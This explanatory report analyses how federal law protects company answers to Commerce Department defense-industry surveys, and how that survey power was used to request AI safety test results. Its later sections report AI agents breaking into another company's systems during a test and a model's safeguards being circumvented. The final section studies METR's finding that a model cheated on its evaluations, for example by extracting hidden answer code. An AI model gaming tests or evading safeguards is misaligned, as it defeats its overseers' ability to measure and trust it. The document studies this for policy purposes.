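The Under Secretary who heads BIS can lift the protection after finding that withholding the information is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". That might be the case if other manufacturers urgently needed to know who had made a defective part. It isn't enough that release would be harmless or that the public would be interested. Neither Section 705(d) nor Part 702 requires the Under Secretary to warn the company, hear its objections or publish the reasons for the decision.

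Anyone who willfully discloses a protected answer without that finding commits a crime, which carries the same maximum penalty as refusing to answer a survey. Because the offense applies to "any person", it could cover contractors and officials at other agencies as well as BIS staff. An employee who accidentally emails the wrong file has probably not acted willfully.

The Trade Secrets Act, a general criminal law, also forbids federal employees to reveal trade secrets and much other business information, including profits, spending and confidential statistics, unless the law authorizes the disclosure. A convicted employee must be fired as well. The act applies however the government got the information, so it would protect most survey answers even if Section 705(d) somehow did not. It would probably not stop a release that the Under Secretary had properly approved, since the law would then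 authorize it.

### BIS staff and the agency that asked for the study

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to read the survey answers to do its work, and Part 702 does not limit which of its employees may see them. In replying to questions from chip companies, BIS promised to follow the federal information-security law, which requires every agency to run a security program for its own systems and for those that contractors operate on its behalf. This general duty does not specify how many people can open a company's file.

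People outside the survey team may also handle the answers. For the Critical Facilities Survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) arranged for companies to submit their forms through a secure Census Bureau website. On the microelectronics survey, BIS budgeted for "compliance support" separately from its employees' pay, so contractors may do some of the follow-up.

The agency that requested the study probably sees more than the public does. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a survey with the Defense Security Service, it told OMB that the resulting database would let both agencies identify "key sole source dependencies", meaning parts that only one supplier makes. Such a supplier is hard to find in a table of percentages, so the Defense Security Service would need either the individual answers or a list of names that BIS had drawn from them.

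The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not always told companies the same thing about who may see their answers. In an older survey of suppliers of military communications and surveillance equipment, BIS wrote that the information "cannot be published or disclosed, other than in aggregate form". A company could reasonably take this to mean that even the Pentagon would see only totals. For the 2022 microelectronics survey, BIS promised only that it would not share individual answers with any "non-government entity". Companies should read that wording as allowing BIS to share their answers within the government.

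### Other agencies

Suppose BIS has collected the customer lists of every titanium producer. Section 705(d) is unclear on whether BIS may share them with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law. The Under Secretary must first make a national-defense finding if "disclosed" means revealed to anyone outside BIS, but not if it means revealed to the public.

The history of the section supports both readings. In 1953 Congress added a paragraph that barred disclosure of price-control information "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. The general rule does not mention other agencies, so Congress may have meant to let agencies share everything else with each other. But Congress also seems to have thought that a ban on disclosure would keep the information from the Justice Department unless there was an exception.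 Congress repealed the paragraph in 1992 and left the general rule unchanged.

The Paperwork Reduction Act lets agencies share information they have collected if other law allows it, so whether BIS may share survey answers still depends on Section 705(d). The Act also subjects employees of the receiving agency to the same disclosure penalties as employees of the collecting agency. A Pentagon analyst who leaked a survey answer could therefore face the same charge as a BIS analyst.

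BIS can probably share answers with an agency that needs them for national defense, since the DPA exists for that purpose and other agencies request most of the studies. The case for sharing is weaker when an agency wants the answers for something unrelated, such as a tax audit. When the telecommunications associations complained in 2011 about how the government would share their members' data, they had identified a gap in the law.

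### Congress

A congressional committee that wanted companies' individual answers, not just the finished report, would have to ask BIS for them or issue a subpoena. Section 705(d) does not mention Congress, and BIS's promise about non-government entities does not cover it.

BIS could not rely on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to refuse a congressional request, because FOIA does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. BIS would have to argue that Section 705(d) itself forbids the disclosure. A committee could cite *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), in which a federal appeals court refused to stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving a congressional subcommittee confidential data on the company's natural gas reserves. The law in that case restricted making such information public, and the court did not consider giving it to a subcommittee to be making it public. Section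 705(d) is broader because it applies to information being "published or disclosed", so the case may not settle the matter.

BIS and the committee would most likely negotiate, and BIS could offer a briefing or let committee staff read the answers without taking copies. A company has little control after that. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in a hearing or debate, so the criminal penalty in Section 705(d) would not apply to a senator who read out an answer there.

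### Courts

A survey answer could matter in a lawsuit between two private companies. For example, if a chip buyer accused its supplier of hiding the chips' origin, the buyer would want to see what the supplier had told BIS. The buyer could ask either BIS or the supplier for the answer.

BIS would object that Section 705(d) prohibits the disclosure. Courts have sometimes accepted such arguments. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Supreme Court protected raw census data from the parties to a lawsuit as well as from public requests. But the census law restricts access in much more detail than Section 705(d), which does not mention courts or lawsuits. Rather than withhold the answer entirely, a judge might read it privately or allow only the lawyers to see it.

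The supplier would find it harder to refuse, because it still has its own copy and the records behind it. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court let the government obtain a paper company's own copies of its census reports. Congress then changed the census law to protect such copies, but it has not made a similar change to Section 705. A company therefore can't count on its copy being safe from a court order just because it sent the original to BIS.

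### The public and the Freedom of Information Act

Any member of the public can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a company's survey answers under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which requires federal agencies to release their records unless an exemption applies. In its fact sheet for the microelectronics survey, BIS stated that responses are exempt from FOIA requests. But an agency cannot create an exemption by promising one, so BIS can withhold the answers only if one of the law's exemptions covers them.

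Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers most submissions. It protects trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. A closely guarded customer list that a company sends to BIS under Section 705 fits that description well.

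Exemption 4 doesn't cover information that comes from a federal agency, although BIS surveys federal agencies too. Since 2016, an agency can also generally use the exemption only if it expects some harm from releasing the particular information.

Exemption 3 would avoid both problems. It covers information that another statute protects, and the agency doesn't have to show that release would cause harm. To qualify, a law passed after 2009 must specifically cite the exemption, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's guide to FOIA. Section 705(d) dates from 1950, so it need only meet the older test. Under that test, the law must leave officials no discretion over whether to withhold the information, set particular criteria for withholding, or refer to particular types of information.

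No court appears to have decided whether Section 705(d) qualifies under Exemption 3. The Justice Department's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists laws that courts have accepted, and Section 705(d) is not among them. The list also omits laws that no court has considered, so this absence doesn't mean that a court has rejected it.

The government relies on Section 705(d) anyway. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Used by Federal Departments and Agencies in Conjunction with Exemption 3*, a compilation of agencies' reports for fiscal year 2025, shows that the Commerce Department cited the section four times, compared with 64 times for the law that protects export-license applications. The Justice Department puts an asterisk next to each law that a court has accepted, and Section 705(d) has none. The listing therefore records Commerce's use of the section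 and does not amount to the Justice Department's approval.

Commerce has not always listed Section 705(d). The U.S. Department of Commerce's undated list, *Exemption 3 Statutes*, omits the section but includes another part of the DPA, which protects companies' filings with the committee that reviews foreign investment. Several entries have no case beside them, so Commerce did not limit the list to laws with court approval. The omission may be an oversight, or the list may be old.

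A court would probably find that Section 705(d) qualifies. The best comparison is the export-license law, which requires Commerce to withhold information about applications unless the Secretary finds that releasing it is in the national interest. Section 705(d) similarly bans disclosure but lets a senior official make an exception. The Justice Department's list cites three federal appeals courts that have accepted the export-license law or its predecessor.

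A requester could argue that Section 705(d) lacks adequate criteria for withholding information. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 3* quotes a D.C. Circuit decision under which a law's criteria are adequate only if Congress recognized a danger in releasing particular data and gave officials a formula for identifying it. The Atomic Energy Act has such a formula, which lets officials release nuclear data only if they can do so "without undue risk to the common defense and security". Under Section 705(d), officials instead ask whether secrecy would harm the national defense, so even an answer that would be harmless to release stays secret if the company requests it. But a court could accept the section under Exemption 3 solely because it refers to a particular type of information, namely what the government obtains under Section 705.

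The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in a letter to software companies that even the fact that a company took part in the survey was exempt from FOIA. This is BIS's broadest claim and its weakest, because BIS usually draws up the mailing list itself and so has not "obtained" the names on it from the companies. It would have a better argument for withholding the names of companies that replied, because that list could show competitors who makes a sensitive product.

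### If the Act expires or BIS decides to release an answer

Section 705(d) might lose its force if the DPA lapses, as it could on 11 December 2026. The Commerce Department faced this problem when the law that made export license applications confidential expired. The President had kept the export rules in force under emergency powers, and in *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. Department of Commerce* (2003), the D.C. Circuit let Commerce keep withholding the applications under Exemption 3, although one judge dissented.

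That ruling may not help survey respondents, because the emergency law it involved mainly covers foreign property and transactions. They could instead rely on Section 706 of the DPA, which preserves lawsuits over rights that arose before the Act ended. A company that submitted its answers while Section 705(d) was in force could argue that it had already acquired a right to confidentiality. Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act would still apply regardless.

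A company that learns BIS is about to release its answers can ask a court to block the release. The Supreme Court ruled in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act itself but can argue in court that an agency's decision to release information is unlawful. Sunoco Pipeline sued the Department of Transportation this way, and a federal district court refused to dismiss the case in September 2023, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sunoco Pipeline L.P. v. DOT*. The court held that the company had adequately alleged that the release would violate the Trade Secrets Act and that its modeling data were commercial information, though the company still had to prove its case. A 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to notify a company before they release its confidential business information under FOIA, which gives the company time to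 sue.

### Can the government use an answer against the company?

A company has no clear protection against this. BIS has promised both drug companies (on its *Industrial Base Surveys* page) and chip companies that individual answers will not affect government funding, but neither promise covers export licenses, fines, criminal investigations or tariffs.

The drug-ingredient page also describes forecasts as being for "aggregate, statistical purposes", which suggests that BIS would not use a mistaken forecast against anyone. But this limit applies only to forecasts, not to a company's answers about last year's customers or foreign employees.

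Section 705(d) restricts who may see a company's answers, but not how the government may use them. Some other laws give stronger protection. For example, the law governing the Commerce Department's surveys of international investment allows it to use the answers only for analysis and statistics, and forbids their use for taxation, investigation or regulation.

This matters because BIS also enforces export controls. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country and may require a license. An investigator could search BIS's license records for facilities that reported Iranian employees in the Critical Facilities Survey but had never applied for a license. A missing application would not prove a violation, because the employees may never have seen controlled technology, but it would be an obvious reason to start investigating.

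BIS would probably not need a national-defense finding to pass a file from one of its offices to another, since that is hard to describe as disclosure. BIS consulted its enforcement office on the draft questionnaire for a survey with the Defense Security Service, but this does not show that the office saw the answers.

The main legal limit is that a survey must serve the purposes of the DPA, so a company could object to one that BIS sent to find export violations. It would have a weaker case if BIS ran a genuine industry study and an analyst happened to notice something suspicious. An investigator could then use the answer as a lead, demand the underlying records under export-control law, and never show the survey in court. A company that sees a possible violation in its own answers should get legal advice before the deadline, because omitting or falsifying them could be a separate crime.

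### How BIS turns answers into published figures

BIS's analysts can count the companies that gave a particular answer, or add up quantities such as sales, staff or chips. For example, they counted the manufacturers in the 2024 chip survey that could not trace their chips, and BIS published the percentage without identifying the companies.

A percentage calculated from totals gives large companies more weight than an average of company percentages does. If one manufacturer uses 900 million chips, 2 percent of them Chinese, and another uses 100 million, 12 percent of them Chinese, together they use 30 million Chinese chips out of a billion, or 3 percent. Averaging the two companies' percentages would give 7 percent. BIS can publish the 3 percent without revealing either company's figure, although this protection weakens when there are very few respondents.

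Section 705(d) has no explicit exception for combined figures, although some other confidentiality laws do. For example, one of the agriculture laws on the Justice Department's list lets officials release information in a statistical form that does not identify who supplied it. BIS evidently assumes that a properly combined total is no longer the information the company submitted. That is sensible, since an industry study would otherwise be nearly impossible to publish, but it means BIS must make sure that nobody can work out a single company's answer from the total.

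### Is the secrecy justified?

These surveys ask for information that would be very useful to a competitor, such as a drug company's ten largest customers or its dependence on a single factory for a key ingredient. The company must give BIS this information even if it has promised a supplier secrecy, so it seems fair for the government to take over the duty to keep it secret.

Confidentiality should also produce better answers. BIS can force a company to respond, but it relies on the company's staff to make careful estimates and to admit what they don't know. A purchasing manager who expects competitors to read the form has a reason to be vague. BIS similarly says that Exemption 4 helps the government get reliable information. The argument is plausible, but BIS has not published a comparison of confidential and public surveys that would show how large the effect is.

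Because outsiders cannot see individual companies' answers, they cannot check the results, even when a few large companies largely determine them, as in the chip survey. In the example above, if the larger manufacturer had miscounted and its true share was 4 percent, the correct combined figure would be 4.8 percent instead of 3 percent. An economist who suspected such a mistake could not look at the manufacturer's answer or repeat the calculation. That would matter if the government used the figure to justify a tariff or a subsidy. The 2011 telecommunications study is even harder to assess because BIS did not release the combined findings to the public.

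Others could independently check some of BIS's work without publishing anyone's answers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, has a legal right to inspect their records and could rerun BIS's calculations. The Census Bureau lets approved researchers analyze confidential business data in secure facilities and reviews their results before release. BIS could not easily copy that arrangement after promising companies not to share individual answers outside the government.

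BIS could at least publish the figures needed to calculate a response rate. In a study of several hundred companies, those figures would reveal no trade secrets.

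## How was the survey power used to ask for AI safety test results?

The Commerce Department has used Section 705 at least once to ask AI developers for safety test results, in a mandatory survey it sent in January 2024. That September, BIS proposed a rule that would have made the largest developers report every quarter. BIS never finalized the rule, and the proposal appears to have been dormant since President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

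### The order of October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered many areas of AI policy, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from AI companies under the DPA. Companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showing that they intended to, would have to keep the government informed "on an ongoing basis". Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large AI computing cluster would have to report its location and computing power.

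A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that could also help someone do serious harm. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), defines it as a model that is trained on broad data, generally without human labeling, is useful for a wide range of tasks, and has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model must also be very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to become good at them.

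The definition gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards, so a company could not avoid reporting by training its chatbot to refuse questions about nerve gas.

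The order required developers to report their training plans and how they protected the training process from attack. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the parameters, which are all a thief needs to copy the model) and how they protected the weights. Finally, they had to report the results of red-team tests and what they had done about any problems. BIS later attributed a fourth category to the order, "other information" about safety, reliability or national security risks, but the order lists only the first three.

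### The pilot survey of January 2024

BIS issued the survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported the new requirement three days later. BIS described the survey as mandatory in the proposed rule and called it a "pilot survey" in its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

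At least some recipients answered. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce proposes new reporting requirement for advanced AI developers and cloud computing* says that Commerce had collected initial responses from "major AI developers and compute providers" by September, but does not name or count them. BIS estimated that month that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds in its proposed rule, which suggests that few companies received the survey. But the pilot also went to companies that were only planning a model, so the number could have been higher.

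BIS has said little about the survey's questions. According to the Federal Register (2024), BIS used the survey to collect information "responsive to the requirements" of Section 4.2(a), so it presumably asked about training, weights and red-team results. That description doesn't include the wording of the questions, which matters a good deal for test results because a company could answer a question about bioweapons tests with one sentence or a 100-page report, depending on what BIS asked for.

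Neither the proposed rule nor the press release gives the pilot's OMB control number. It was probably 0694-0119, the number for BIS's generic clearance, because the "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" that BIS listed under that clearance in 2025 is very likely the pilot. BIS is not known to have sent AI developers any other survey.

It is also unclear what BIS learned from the survey. The press release says that quarterly reports would be "vital" for making sure that AI is safe and reliable, but it mentions no survey findings. In the proposed rule, BIS wrote that its training threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". For this it cited a public list of large models by the research group Epoch AI rather than the survey, even though it had just asked the leading developers what they were training.

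BIS did not say in either document how many companies received the survey, how many refused, or whether any company had found a dangerous capability. Only the last would have been hard to publish without exposing a particular company.

### Which companies would have had to report?

BIS announced its proposed rule on 9 September 2024 and published it two days later. The rule would have added section 702.7 to Part 702, BIS's survey regulations. Companies would have had to report if they were training a very large AI model or acquiring or building a very large group of computers, or if they planned to do either within six months.

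The training threshold was more than 10^26 computational operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. An operation is one basic calculation, such as multiplying or adding two numbers. AI training mostly consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, which BIS would have counted as two operations.

The threshold applied to "any AI model training run", so the company would have had to notify BIS even if the model was not a dual-use foundation model. For example, a weather-forecasting model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train would have required a notice, although most of BIS's follow-up questions would have been about dual-use models. The developer of a dangerous model trained with computing power slightly below the threshold would have had to notify BIS only if it met the separate threshold for computers.

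The proposal is less clear about models that developers train in stages. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model on text and another 4 × 10^25 to improve it with human feedback. Neither stage passes the threshold, but together they use 1.2 × 10^26. BIS's definition of training covers both stages, which suggests that the company should add them up. But BIS also defines a training run as "any process" by which a model learns from data, so the company could argue that it had completed two separate runs.

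A group of computers, or cluster, would have had to be theoretically capable of more than 10^20 operations a second for AI training, with its machines connected, directly or through one another, by links faster than 300 gigabits a second. BIS did not count speed gained from "sparsity", a shortcut in which a chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation, because it can double the advertised speed.

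An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip at the time, can do roughly 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so a cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations a second would have had about 100,000 of them. Half as many would have been enough with 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise, and the proposal didn't specify which to use. A cluster running at 10^20 operations a second would reach the other threshold, 10^26 operations, in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. In practice, chips run well below their theoretical speed during training, and at 40 percent of that speed it would take about a month.

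The executive order's provisional cluster threshold set the link speed at 100 gigabits per second and counted only machines in a single data center. BIS later raised the speed to 300, which would have excluded some clusters with slower links. It also dropped the single-data-center condition, so a company could no longer avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between two sites if the link between them was fast enough.

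The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. BIS planned to cover these models in a separate survey, but no such survey is publicly known.

The duty would have applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, and to universities and other organizations. It would also have applied to citizens, permanent residents and anyone else located in the United States, but BIS expected to hear only from "well-resourced technology companies".

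### How the quarterly reports would have worked

A company would first have emailed BIS a list of its large training runs and clusters. BIS would then have sent more detailed questions, including some about safety tests.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Company notifies BIS of current activities and plans for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| BIS sends its questions | None |
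| Company answers | 30 calendar days after receiving them |
| Company corrects an incomplete notice or answer | 14 calendar days after BIS asks, repeated if necessary |
| Company answers questions clarifying its earlier answers | 7 calendar days, with an extension on request |

A developer that plans to start a large training run in August would include it in its notice of 15 April, which has to cover plans up to 15 October. If BIS sent its questions on 1 May, the developer would have until 31 May to answer. If BIS told the developer on 10 June that its answers had gaps, a complete version would be due on 24 June. The answer to a clarifying question sent on 1 July would be due on 8 July, a week before the next quarterly notice.

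The developer would have no safety results for the August model in this first round, because the model would not exist yet. The developer could describe its plans and security and report tests of earlier models, but it would have to report the new model's results in a later quarter. The proposal had no faster procedure for a company that discovered a dangerous capability between reports, although BIS could have asked about such capabilities in its questions.

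The planning window also had a gap. If a company decided on 20 April to start a run in May, it would not have had to tell BIS until 15 July, by which time the run could be over.

A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this by email for seven quarters in a row. For example, a developer whose only large run was in the first quarter of 2025 would have sent its last confirmation on 15 January 2027. Companies that had completed the pilot survey would have had to report only changes to their answers.

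### Which test results did BIS want?

The proposed rule would have required companies to report how their dual-use foundation models performed in "relevant AI red-team testing". They would also have had to describe what they had done to meet their safety objectives, such as changing a model to improve its results on those tests. BIS defined AI red-teaming as looking for flaws in an AI system, such as harmful or discriminatory output, unexpected behavior and ways to misuse the system.

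BIS did not define "relevant" in the rule itself. But in its introduction, it said it needed any red-team results on four subjects, which came from the executive order:

- whether the model makes it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it can discover software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them
- whether it can use software or other tools to influence real or virtual events
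- whether it could copy itself or spread

The introduction also included a request for the results of reliability tests. These measure how often a system does its ordinary job correctly, whereas in red-team tests people try to break it.

The four listed subjects omit parts of BIS's own definition of a dangerous model, which includes models that help with chemical or nuclear weapons or deceive human overseers. The press release did mention chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. BIS could still have asked about all of these, because the rule stated that its questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics.

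BIS was asking for much more information about testing than it usually does. In the 2011 telecommunications survey, companies only had to report how often they had found suspicious functions in their equipment. An AI developer would have had to report how its model performed in tests and what the developer changed afterward.

The proposed rule would not have required developers to run any tests. A developer that had never checked whether its model could help with bioweapons would have had no results to report on that subject. The rule also didn't set a standard format, a minimum number of attempts or a common scoring method. BIS would have specified the form of the answers in its instructions to each company, so it could still have asked for such details later. The executive order had tied the test results to red-teaming guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another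 Commerce agency, but BIS did not mention that guidance in its proposal.

### Why BIS said it needed the results

BIS tied the reports to the defense industry in four ways. The government needed to know which American companies could supply advanced models, in case it had to encourage more development. It needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for military equipment, where an error could kill someone. It also had to know whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. Finally, the government had to prepare the defense industry for enemies that used such models, for instance to develop weapons.

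Reliability tests clearly serve the second purpose, since a manufacturer that puts an AI model into a missile launcher needs to know how often the model fails. The bioweapons tests fit only the last purpose. BIS argued that knowing about a dangerous capability would help the government decide whether the defense industry needed new investment to counter it, or whether developers needed better protection against theft and misuse.

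The Institute for Law & AI noted that the government had mostly used Section 705's broad wording for one-off assessments, whereas the proposed reports could have continued indefinitely. Lawfare later listed the Defense Production Act among the few laws that might let a president require vetting of AI models, but said the question was hard to assess until the administration explained how it interpreted the law.

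### What BIS asked the public

BIS accepted comments until 11 October 2024, which gave companies and the public 30 days. It particularly wanted comments on how often companies should report, how it should collect and store the answers, and where it should set the thresholds. Commenters could file a confidential version alongside the public one, so the docket (BIS-2024-0047) may not show every argument in full.

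An agency normally responds to significant comments when it publishes a final rule. BIS never published one, so it gave no such response explaining which suggestions it accepted or why it rejected the others. The proposal does show where the main difficulties were.

BIS argued that a fixed quarterly reporting schedule would keep the government up to date and help companies plan their work. The alternative would be to require a notice whenever a company starts a large training run or finishes its safety tests. BIS would then get the information sooner, but companies would have less predictable deadlines, and BIS would have to trust them to decide when testing was finished.

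BIS called the information it would collect "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it, but the rule would have had companies send their first notices to an ordinary email address. A notice might reveal that a developer planned to train its next major model within six months, which would be useful to its competitors. BIS left open how companies would submit the test results and security details that came later.

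The usual confidentiality rules would have applied to everything companies submitted. BIS did not say which other agencies would see the test results, although its reasons for collecting them imply that at least the Defense Department would use them. It also did not mention the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce center that was already arranging to test models itself.

BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies together. If 15 companies reported, that would be about 333 hours each, or 83 hours a quarter:

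5,000 ÷ 15 ÷ 4 ≈ 83 hours

An ordinary survey takes 8 to 14 hours, according to BIS, and a company usually does it once. If only five companies had to respond, BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year would come to 250 hours per company each quarter. That is still a small expense for a business that can afford 100,000 AI chips, but the safety and security staff who know the answers would have to do the work. BIS did not explain how it arrived at its estimate. It said the addition was too small to require a change in its generic clearance, which allows 308,000 hours a year.

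### What happened to the proposal?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* later described the order as "now-repealed". On 23 January, Trump signed another order telling officials to review all actions taken under the old one and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his AI policy.

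The revocation ended the instruction for Commerce to collect the reports, but BIS kept its power to send surveys, which comes from the DPA and the 2012 executive order on defense production. The revocation also did not automatically cancel the proposed rule, which BIS could have finished under its other authority, withdrawn or left pending.

The Bureau of Industry and Security seems to have taken no further action on its AI proposal. A Federal Register tracking site's copy from early 2026 still labels it a proposed rule and links to no final version. The *Regulatory Reform Report* from the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs lists nine actions that Commerce completed in fiscal year 2025, and the AI proposal is not one of them.

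The proposal is also missing from two Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summaries of Commerce's regulatory plans, *Exports, trade remedy proceedings among rules on DOC docket*, on the 2025 agenda, and *Tariffs, trade remedies, export controls among rules on DOC docket*, on the 2026 agenda. Both list withdrawn rules as well as pending ones. The omission is only weak evidence, because the summaries cover rules that affect international trade and could have skipped a domestic reporting rule. The proposal is best described as dormant as of December 2026, since no notice of withdrawal, final rule or revival has come to light.

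In November 2026, BIS formally rescinded a Biden-era AI rule that is easy to confuse with the reporting proposal. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), this was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which controlled exports of advanced chips and model weights. BIS announced the replacement, also an export control, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The reporting proposal never took effect, so BIS had nothing to rescind.

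BIS would probably have to ask for comments again if it wanted to revive the proposal. The proposal's count of affected companies and its estimate of the work required of them date from 2024, and it gives the revoked order as its reason.

### Has the government tried again?

There is no public sign that the government used Section 705 on an AI developer in 2025 or 2026, even after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. A survey could still have taken place, because BIS can send a letter to a few companies without a press release, and the companies may prefer not to mention it. The evidence is weakest for the most recent months, because BIS usually needs time to draft a survey and get it approved.

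The government mostly asked for voluntary cooperation instead of using the survey power. By May 2026, all five major American developers had agreed to give Commerce's testing center early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The center, formerly the AI Safety Institute, had completed more than 40 assessments. These assessments differ from the evidence BIS wanted in 2024 because the government's testers examine the models themselves and do not have to rely on a company's account of its own tests.

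Reports at the time suggested that the administration was also considering a mandatory review before release. However, the executive order Trump signed in June made the review voluntary. It would give agencies up to 30 days to test a model before the developer released it outside the government (Reuters, *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*, 2026).

The White House finished a framework for these tests on 3 August but did not release it. The administration also did not disclose the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that by November the administration had asked officials at the Commerce center to report informally to a White House office.

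Commerce did use compulsion against one developer that summer, but under export-control law rather than Section 705 (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*). On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreign users, so it shut the models off for everyone.

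The order restricted who could use the models and did not request test results. Commerce reportedly acted after another American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. The 2024 proposal would have required the developer to report such a problem if its own red team had found it.

Congress could also create a reporting duty without using the survey power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a draft bill from June 2026, would require certain AI developers to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. Incident reports cover things that have already gone wrong, but BIS had also wanted the results of tests in which nothing went wrong.

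## How well does a survey suit AI safety test results?

A survey would be a good way to get every leading AI developer to answer the same questions, but it would be a poor way to learn of a new danger in time to act on it. Alan Estevez, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said when the bureau announced its AI proposal in 2024 that the reports would build on its "long history" of defense surveys. That history helps, because BIS can already compel answers and has rules for keeping them confidential. But most of its surveys covered slow-changing industries with hundreds of companies. AI test results go out of date within months, come from a handful of developers, and mean little without details of how the testers worked.

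### How often would BIS have to ask?

Section 705 sets no limit on how often the government may ask for information. BIS called its surveys "one-time exercises" in the Federal Register in 2015, but it was explaining why it couldn't predict how many small businesses it would survey, so the phrase is less of an obstacle to regular reporting than it seems. The definition of a survey in Part 702 is a bigger obstacle, because it covers requests that support an assessment of an industry or technology and "the development of a corresponding study". Quarterly reports with no study at the end fit that definition poorly, so BIS had good reason to propose a separate section for AI.

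AI models change faster than factories, so survey answers about them can go out of date sooner. A titanium plant can probably make about as much this year as it did last year. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes problems in tests that went back only to April 2026, but the tests involved three models that did not all behave the same way. BIS would have learned little about the newest model from an answer about the oldest. If BIS then took its usual 12 to 18 months to produce a report, developers might have replaced all three.

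An occasional survey could still cover how developers test their models, which probably changes more slowly than the models do. BIS could ask developers who does the testing, which dangers they look for, how long they keep the records and who can stop a release. It asked similar questions about cybersecurity in the Critical Facilities Survey.

Fixed reporting dates work badly for the results themselves. Under the 2024 proposal, a developer that finished testing a model on 16 July might not have had to report the results until after its 15 October notice, even if it released the model in August. BIS could avoid that delay by requiring a report whenever a developer finishes a major round of tests, releases a model or substantially changes its safeguards.

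### One test, three results

In June 2026, METR, an organization that tests AI models, got three very different results from one set of tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It was trying to measure the model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

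The model often cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of software, and the result depended heavily on how it scored those attempts:

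| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

As a simplified example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30 percent, so the time horizon is shorter than 20 hours. Counting it as success gives 70 percent, so the horizon is longer. Leaving out the four cheating attempts gives three successes in six, or 50 percent, so the horizon is exactly 20 hours.

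METR did not consider any of its three figures robust. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, so the interval for that method extends to 11,400 hours. The figure of over 270 hours is far above the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

If BIS had sent OpenAI a form with one box labeled "time horizon in hours", OpenAI could have entered any of the three figures and honestly certified its answer. The choice would also have changed how GPT-5.6 Sol compared with its competitors. At 11.3 hours, it was about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer. If another developer counted cheating as success, the difference in scoring alone could make its model look over 20 times as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

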